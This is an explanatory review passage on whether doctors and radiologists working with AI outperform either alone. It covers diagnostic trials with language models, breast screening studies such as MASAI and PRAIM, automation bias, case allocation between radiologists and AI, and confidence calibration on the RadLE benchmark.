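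The augmentation figures, by contrast, may be too high. Both reviews found signs that small studies reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures. Neither found clear signs of this pattern for synergy.

Before the 2024 review appeared, one of its peer reviewers raised a more basic objection, that average performance was the wrong thing to measure. In correspondence published in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer argued that people insist on supervising AI in high-stakes settings because they worry about errors in unusual cases, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. The authors agreed that this was important and added the suggestion to weight errors by the harm they cause, but they did not reanalyse the experiments that way. The review therefore cannot show whether people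 prevented the worst errors, and preventing such errors is the main reason many governments give for keeping people in control of weapons.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to find out how good their AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies in the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

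The average synergy was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. That seems plausible, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

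But the evidence for this is weak. Only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments. They also point out that feedback helps only if it is accurate and timely, and if people can see something in a case that predicts whether the AI will be right.

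In the three studies with case-by-case data, participants gradually learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This learning would reduce the loss but would not by itself produce synergy, because a person who always follows the AI only matches it. To beat the AI, people also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

### Doctors and language models

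Studies of doctors diagnosing written cases with language models show both outcomes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on six cases. Some could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and others had only conventional resources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who could use it.

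GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial was small. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, though its search excluded preprints. One explanation the trial's researchers discussed was that doctors had too little practice writing prompts. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial, took up this idea with a version of GPT-4 customised to work through a case with the doctor.

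GPT-4 was more helpful when doctors had to decide what to do next for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about five cases. The median score was 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 34% for doctors without it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, which is augmentation, but they did not beat GPT-4 alone, which would have been synergy.

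A doctor who consults an AI may correct a wrong diagnosis or abandon a correct one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that both happen. It reports a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that doctors put right after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. The paper subtracts the second rate from the first to get a "net benefit", but this can be positive even when accuracy falls. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases, corrects 30% of the 20 errors and abandons 10% of the 80 correct diagnoses. The net benefit is 20 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 80% to 78% because the doctor gains 6 correct diagnoses and loses 8. The same misleading rate does more harm when doctors are more accurate to begin with, because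 they have more correct diagnoses to lose. The AI helped most with extremely rare diseases, where doctors' initial accuracy was lowest.

Results look better when nobody has to decide whether to follow the AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used more than 2,100 written cases with known answers. Medical professionals and five language models had diagnosed the cases separately, and the researchers combined their diagnoses statistically to simulate groups. Groups containing both people and models were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models. The comparison with groups of models matters most because it shows that the gain did not come just from having more opinions.

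Groups of models beat 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, according to *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a press release from Science of Intelligence, one of the institutes involved. But when the models failed, people often knew the answer, and adding even one person to a group of models improved it substantially. The theory predicts this pattern when members' errors overlap little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice.

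The two kinds of study differ in their cases, models and scoring, as well as in who did the combining. Goh and colleagues tested real doctors using an AI, while Zöller and colleagues formed their groups only on a computer. Together, the studies suggest that doctors know things that language models miss, and that giving a doctor a chatbot is a poor way to use that knowledge.

Newer models do better against people than older ones did. In 2026, *Science* published a study comparing doctors with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports results for 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the written records available at three stages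 of care. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows the share of cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 alone | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

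The AI did better at every stage, and its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. But no doctor worked with o1, so the study doesn't show whether a team would have done better still. On the management cases from the earlier trial, a related model, o1-preview, scored 86%, compared with 41% for doctors who had used GPT-4. This doesn't test teamwork either, because the doctors used an older model than the one they were compared with. Brodeur and colleagues say that their results reflect only the model's performance, and they call for studies of how people and language models work together.

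The percentages also don't show how much a doctor could have added. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases and the better doctor missed it in 46%. If their misses were independent, at least one of them would have been right in about 84% of cases. If o1 found every diagnosis that the doctor found, the figure would be 66%, the same as for o1 alone.

A separate test looked at diagnoses that a doctor must not miss because of the harm that would follow. In 18 training cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses at triage, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or doctors listed. A real difference could easily go undetected with so few cases. The model's clear lead in general diagnosis therefore does not establish that it is safer where mistakes do the most harm. Raj Manrai, one of the researchers, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than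 ER doctors* that nobody involved believed the findings supported replacing doctors with AI. The models worked from text alone, while doctors also see and hear their patients, which may be the source of their independent information.

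## What have the trials of AI in breast screening shown?

Breast screening has provided the largest tests of human-AI teams on real decisions. Radiologists examine breast X-rays (mammograms) from women with no known cancer, and find a tumour in fewer than one woman in 100. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (double reading). They can discuss difficult cases with colleagues at a consensus meeting. They then clear the woman or recall her for further tests, which may include a biopsy.

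In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Two radiologists reading the same mammogram still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. On review, about 20–30% of the earlier mammograms show highly suspicious signs. Counting interval cancers is the main way to measure what a screening method misses, because researchers would otherwise know only about the cancers found at screening.

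### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI. The AI was Transpara, a commercial program. The new procedure had four steps:

1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
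3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images unaided. If the score was 8 or higher, they then turned on marks showing the areas that Transpara rated as suspicious.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred her to a consensus meeting. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to work on. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity.

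| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. A lower threshold for recall cannot explain the gain, because it would also have led to more false alarms, and there was no clear increase in those.

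The trial's main purpose was to check that the reduced workload did not lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and therefore does not show that AI reduced them.

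The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and 338 / (338 + 82) gives the reported sensitivity of 80.5%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet the totals are 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of that gap may be due to chance, and the rest presumably consists of cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or that would never have harmed anyone.

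Detecting more cancers may help patients if it finds them one screening round earlier, but not if it leads to treatment of harmless ones. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to become dangerous. However, Sánchez points out that it did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for measuring deaths, but the trial found no clear difference in that rate.

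MASAI shows that a redesigned team, with one or two radiologists and an AI, does at least as well as two radiologists. That is more than ordinary augmentation, because the comparison is with two people instead of one. The trial could not test for synergy, because it had no group in which AI decided alone. It also changed several things at once, so the gain could have come from the triage, the marks, the visible scores or the instruction about the top 1%.

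Lång told AuntMinnie that her team plans to run the same AI on the control group's mammograms (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). Her team could then compare the AI alone with two unaided radiologists on the same women. The comparison would somewhat favour the radiologists, because women whom only the AI would have recalled had no further tests, so any cancers they had would count only if they were found later.

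### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered more women than MASAI but did not randomise them. It included 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists could use the AI program Vara MG. The program tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist cleared one of these, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

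After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

More than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers did. They used it more often on easy cases, since Vara tagged 59% of the AI group as normal and 53% of the control group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's own rating of each case and for which radiologists read it. This raised the estimate, as one would expect when the AI group had easier cases. They also tested their method on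 a placebo comparison, in which AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

The safety net shows more directly what the AI contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers diagnosed in the AI group. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show whether any of those women had cancer.

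### AI as an independent reader

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists could see at least some of the AI's output before making a final decision, so their verdicts were not independent of the AI's. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of more than 55,000 women, and the radiologists did their readings without knowing what the AI had found (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

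| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

When the AI was the only first reader, it did about as well as two radiologists, and with one radiologist added, the pair detected 15 more cancers. But the top row does not strictly show AI alone, because people at the consensus stage could overrule the AI's alarms and may have dismissed some real cancers.

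*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been better, or the panel may have been more sceptical of them and recalled only the most obvious cases.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a smaller German study with a similar design, found signs of such scepticism. It used the same algorithm as MASAI on 15,356 women. The consensus meeting recalled 56% of the women flagged by an average radiologist but only 35% of those flagged by the AI. Of the women recalled, 18% of those flagged by the radiologist and 24% of those flagged by the AI had cancer.

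| First readers | Cancers found, of 115 | Sent to consensus | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | about 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

The AI found 14 more cancers than the average radiologist, and the two together found about nine more than the AI alone. But the pair worked under an OR rule, which sent a woman to the meeting if either of them flagged her, and adding the radiologist sent 625 more women there. The nine extra cancers are therefore not clear evidence of synergy.

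A fairer comparison would let the AI flag more women too. Lehnen and colleagues tried this by adding some of the cases that scored 9 and dropping some that scored 10. With that rule, the AI would have flagged at least 107 cancers and sent 1,759 women to consensus. So when the numbers of referrals are similar, the radiologist adds about four cancers rather than about nine. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the results, which biases the comparison toward the AI. But they also assumed that the newly referred women had no cancers beyond those already known, which could understate how many the AI would find.

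The radiologist's contribution may be worth more than the figure of four cancers suggests. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type. But the study had only 12 triple-negative cancers. The AI found 8 of them and the average radiologist about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

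The radiologists' and the AI's errors appear to overlap very little. The average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 13. If those misses were independent, both would miss about three of the same cancers, and they missed about four. But the 115 include only cancers that at least one of the three readers found, so the data leave out those that all three missed, which would show the greatest overlap.

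None of these studies let the AI recall a woman without a radiologist's agreement. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's system, comes closer to testing the AI alone. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first radiologist. The AI was therefore better at separating cancers from harmless cases, with a d′ of 1.68 compared with the radiologist's 1.51. Both sensitivities are far below MASAI's, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted many cancers that were tiny or absent at screening.

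The researchers also ran the system on current patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care. These cases differed enough from the old ones that the alarm threshold had to be reset. An AI's score on past cases therefore may not predict how well it would work alone in a new clinic.

### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

Most mammograms are normal, so letting AI clear the easy ones would save radiologists the most work. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed a form of deferral called decision referral, with an added safety net for cancers the radiologist overlooks.

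A 2022 study used past German mammograms to simulate a radiologist and an AI working together. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, and an unaided radiologist about 87%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. Hospital Healthcare reports a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8% for the combination, with 60.7% of examinations suitable for automation. The team thus had a higher sensitivity than the radiologist alone, even though the AI was the weaker of the two. But German screening uses two radiologists, while the study compared the team with only one, and the only cancers in the test cases were ones that screening had found. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work.

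Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation for the more recent patients in PRAIM, working out what would have happened if nobody had read the 57% of examinations that Vara tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and there would have been 15% fewer recalls than in the control group. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag and found 20 cancers among them, which is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 6 among the other women.

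Without the tags, radiologists might have found more than those 20 cancers. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at images they saw tagged as normal. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups' examinations may have differed.

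*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tests the same idea on a larger scale, using Norwegian records. If an AI had cleared the 70% of examinations it rated least suspicious, it would have cleared 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening (107 of 5,977) and 34.5% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed (625 of 1,812). The AI was about 19 times as likely to clear a cancer that radiologists missed as one that they found. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, but the result suggests that the errors of people and AI overlap much more than the 115 German cancers imply. Having radiologists read the cleared examinations would not have caught those 625 cancers, because two radiologists had already read those examinations.

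By 2026 at least one team had tried clearance in practice. In a prospective Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, AI excluded about two-thirds of examinations and radiologists read the rest. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the detection rate rose by 15%, recalls rose by nearly as much, and the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. Simply lowering the threshold for recall would usually have reduced that share, so the procedure probably improved detection.

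Recalls increased, whereas the PRAIM calculation predicted that they would fall. The two studies used different procedures in different countries, but radiologists may also behave differently once AI has removed the easy cases. A radiologist who knows that every remaining case is riskier than average may recall women more readily, and a calculation based on past decisions cannot account for that. The detection rate also excludes any cancers in the women whose mammograms nobody read, because those cancers would be found only later.

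*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to replace radiologists with autonomous AI. Having AI clear only low-risk cases is a more modest step, and the argument for it depends on which version of the software a clinic uses.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran MASAI's version of Transpara and a newer one on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, in which radiologists had found 737 cancers. The old version gave 32 of these cancers a low-risk score of 1 to 7, and the new version gave 10 such a score. A clinic that cleared all low-risk examinations would have missed 4.3% of the 737 cancers with the old version and 1.4% with the new one. The new version was no better at detecting the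 200 interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. The old version gave its highest score to 90 of them, and the new version to 89.

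## How do radiologists use what the AI tells them?

The screening trials compared whole procedures, so they do not show how a radiologist responds to the AI's opinion of a particular image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals.

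The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the output of CheXpert, or both. CheXpert is an image classifier, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, that estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether to treat or follow up. Thirty-three of them read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, with the AI output, with the history, with both and with neither, at least two weeks apart. The researchers could therefore compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same image with and without the AI output.

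Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers asked five chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition using the image and the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists, though the main results held under several other definitions.

The researchers compared radiologists and AI by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with a condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's scored 0.88. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ rises from about 1.47 to 1.66, so some synergy was possible, but not much.

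Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

### Why the AI's advice did not help on average

The average combines gains and losses. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologists had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologists had already been confident that the condition was absent.

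To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled their final opinions as a weighted sum:

final log-odds = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and the radiologist's own (d), counting as the AI's evidence only what it adds to the radiologist's. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight.

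Underweighting cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who gives sound evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so any change in their decision is an improvement. Correlation neglect can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI, using the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate. But if the AI normally gives a much higher figure to X-rays that look this suspicious, 30% is a reason for doubt. A radiologist who ignores the fact that both estimates rely on the same shadow will raise their own when they should lower it.

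The researchers calculated the AI's evidence with and without allowing for what the radiologist already knew. The version without that allowance predicted the radiologists' final opinions far better. In that version, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own a weight of 0.88 (d). They therefore gave the AI about 30% of the weight they gave themselves, and treated its evidence as independent of their own. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would go from 60% to about 67%.

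The next table groups the readings by how the AI's evidence, as judged by someone who ignores the overlap, compares with its true value. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer (0 or 1).

| How the AI's evidence looks if the overlap is ignored | Share of readings | Effect of advice on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
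| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these effects add up to about +0.002, which is why the average hardly moved. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers did not register this model in advance and had to estimate the overlap by machine learning. But it fits the theoretical work on correlation neglect. Radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that disease was absent, which rules out the simple alternative that they just reported the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease.

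### Does experience protect against bad advice?

The effect of advice differed between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 participants in the same experiment across 15 conditions, measuring error on a scale from 0 to 100. The radiologist the AI helped most improved by 1.4 points, and the one it harmed most got worse by 1.3. Without AI, participants' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

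Years of experience, specialising in chest images and having used AI tools before did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups, and the group expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the other group.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either, although they can appear to in a careless analysis. Someone who reads a set of cases badly through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring unaided skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, and the link between the two was then no longer significant. Any study that reports the largest gains among the weakest readers needs the same check.

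The AI's accuracy on the case mattered more. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, its advice reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, its advice increased their error by 16.8 points. AI errors that large affected only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The last column of the table shows overall accuracy, calculated for the case where 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in those 40.

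| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The very experienced group did slightly better than that, and the other groups did worse. We can't tell from these figures how many of the errors the advice caused, because they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without it. But the groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the advice probably contributed to the sharp drop in accuracy when the suggestions were wrong.

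A study of readers using a language model to interpret chest images also found that expertise helps. Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul had ten readers work through 100 cases with the model's diagnosis and its reasons, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis (odds ratio 0.54). Better-written reasons made all readers less likely to reject correct diagnoses, but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer, but its explanation was well argued, and four of five readers agreed with it.

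These results can be consistent with those of Yu and colleagues. The average effect of advice includes gains when it is right and losses when it is wrong. An expert who resists bad advice may also have less to gain from good advice, so the smaller losses and smaller gains could cancel out. The studies also measured different things. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that among doctors using AI, junior doctors were less accurate than senior ones after adjusting for the type of scan. This doesn't show which group improved more because of AI.

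Advice can also change how carefully people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at those cancers and were less likely to look at them at all. They therefore collected less evidence of their own, which would make their errors more like the AI's. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a busy radiologist who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, quickly reports it as normal and misses a small tumour.

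Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias include showing users the probability behind each output and making them feel accountable, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to doubt these suggestions, because its participants misused the probabilities they saw, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

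### How different is a real clinic?

Lack of effort probably does not explain the results of the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists may not try as hard when no patient depends on them, but those in the experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the images for patient care.

The mix of cases is a bigger problem. Cancer is so rare at breast screening that a set of 50 ordinary mammograms would usually contain none. To measure sensitivity, experimenters must add many more cancers, and to study wrong advice, they must make the AI wrong unusually often. An effect that is large in the laboratory may therefore be small per patient in practice. Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that the AI misses one cancer in five, and that the lack of a flag lowers a radiologist's sensitivity on those cancers from 71% to 39%. The AI would miss 1.2 cancers per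 1,000 women, and its effect on the radiologist would lead to about 0.4 more missed cancers per 1,000 (1.2 × 0.32). MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without, so a screening programme could still find more cancers with AI despite automation bias.

That calculation assumes radiologists react to the AI the same way in both places, and they may not. In a clinic, an AI that reports nothing suspicious is almost always right, so radiologists have good reason to trust it and get little practice at catching its mistakes. They may also learn its weaknesses over months of use. Yu and colleagues could not test whether their participants got better at using the AI over time.

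Experiments that withhold the patient's history make the radiologist look weaker. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which probably means pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without the cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI that uses only the image cannot make that distinction. Radiologists often also have earlier images to compare, but the researchers chose patients who had no previous X-rays, so a doctor with the full record may have more to add than the experiment suggests.

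### Giving people and AI separate cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability. The options were the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's output. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the participants' choices that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss.

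For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. This split would cause less harm from errors than having radiologists read every case unaided, and it would save $4.90 per patient. It would also cause less harm than using the AI alone, because radiologists were more accurate on the cases where the AI was unsure. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to both.

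One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, worked with the cardiologist Eric Topol on a broader proposal for "role separation", published in the journal *Radiology* in 2025. They described three arrangements. The AI could prepare a case, for example by assembling the patient's history, before a radiologist interprets the images. A radiologist could interpret the images first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or a hospital could assign cases by difficulty to the AI, to radiologists or to both. The chest X-ray calculation supports the third arrangement but isn't evidence for or against the other two.

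Even allocation is open to objections. The calculation treats one condition at a time, while an X-ray can show many. If the AI is sure about the lungs but not the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, which removes much of the saving. Also, nobody in the experiment worked under the proposed system. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may judge them differently, as may have happened in the Spanish screening study.

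It may also be too early to give up on assistance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI if radiologists learned to use it properly, and do not rule out that training could teach them. But constant assistance may weaken the skills that make people useful partners. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. Reading some cases unaided would be one way to keep in practice.

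### Does the AI know when to hand over a case?

Like any form of deferral, allocation depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. CheXpert was built for chest X-rays, whereas general models such as ChatGPT will attempt a diagnosis from almost any image. In 2025 a group at Ashoka University in India began testing general models on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project. The best model at first got about 30% right. By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists, as the group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

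The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, also tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and its accuracy was close to the radiologists'.

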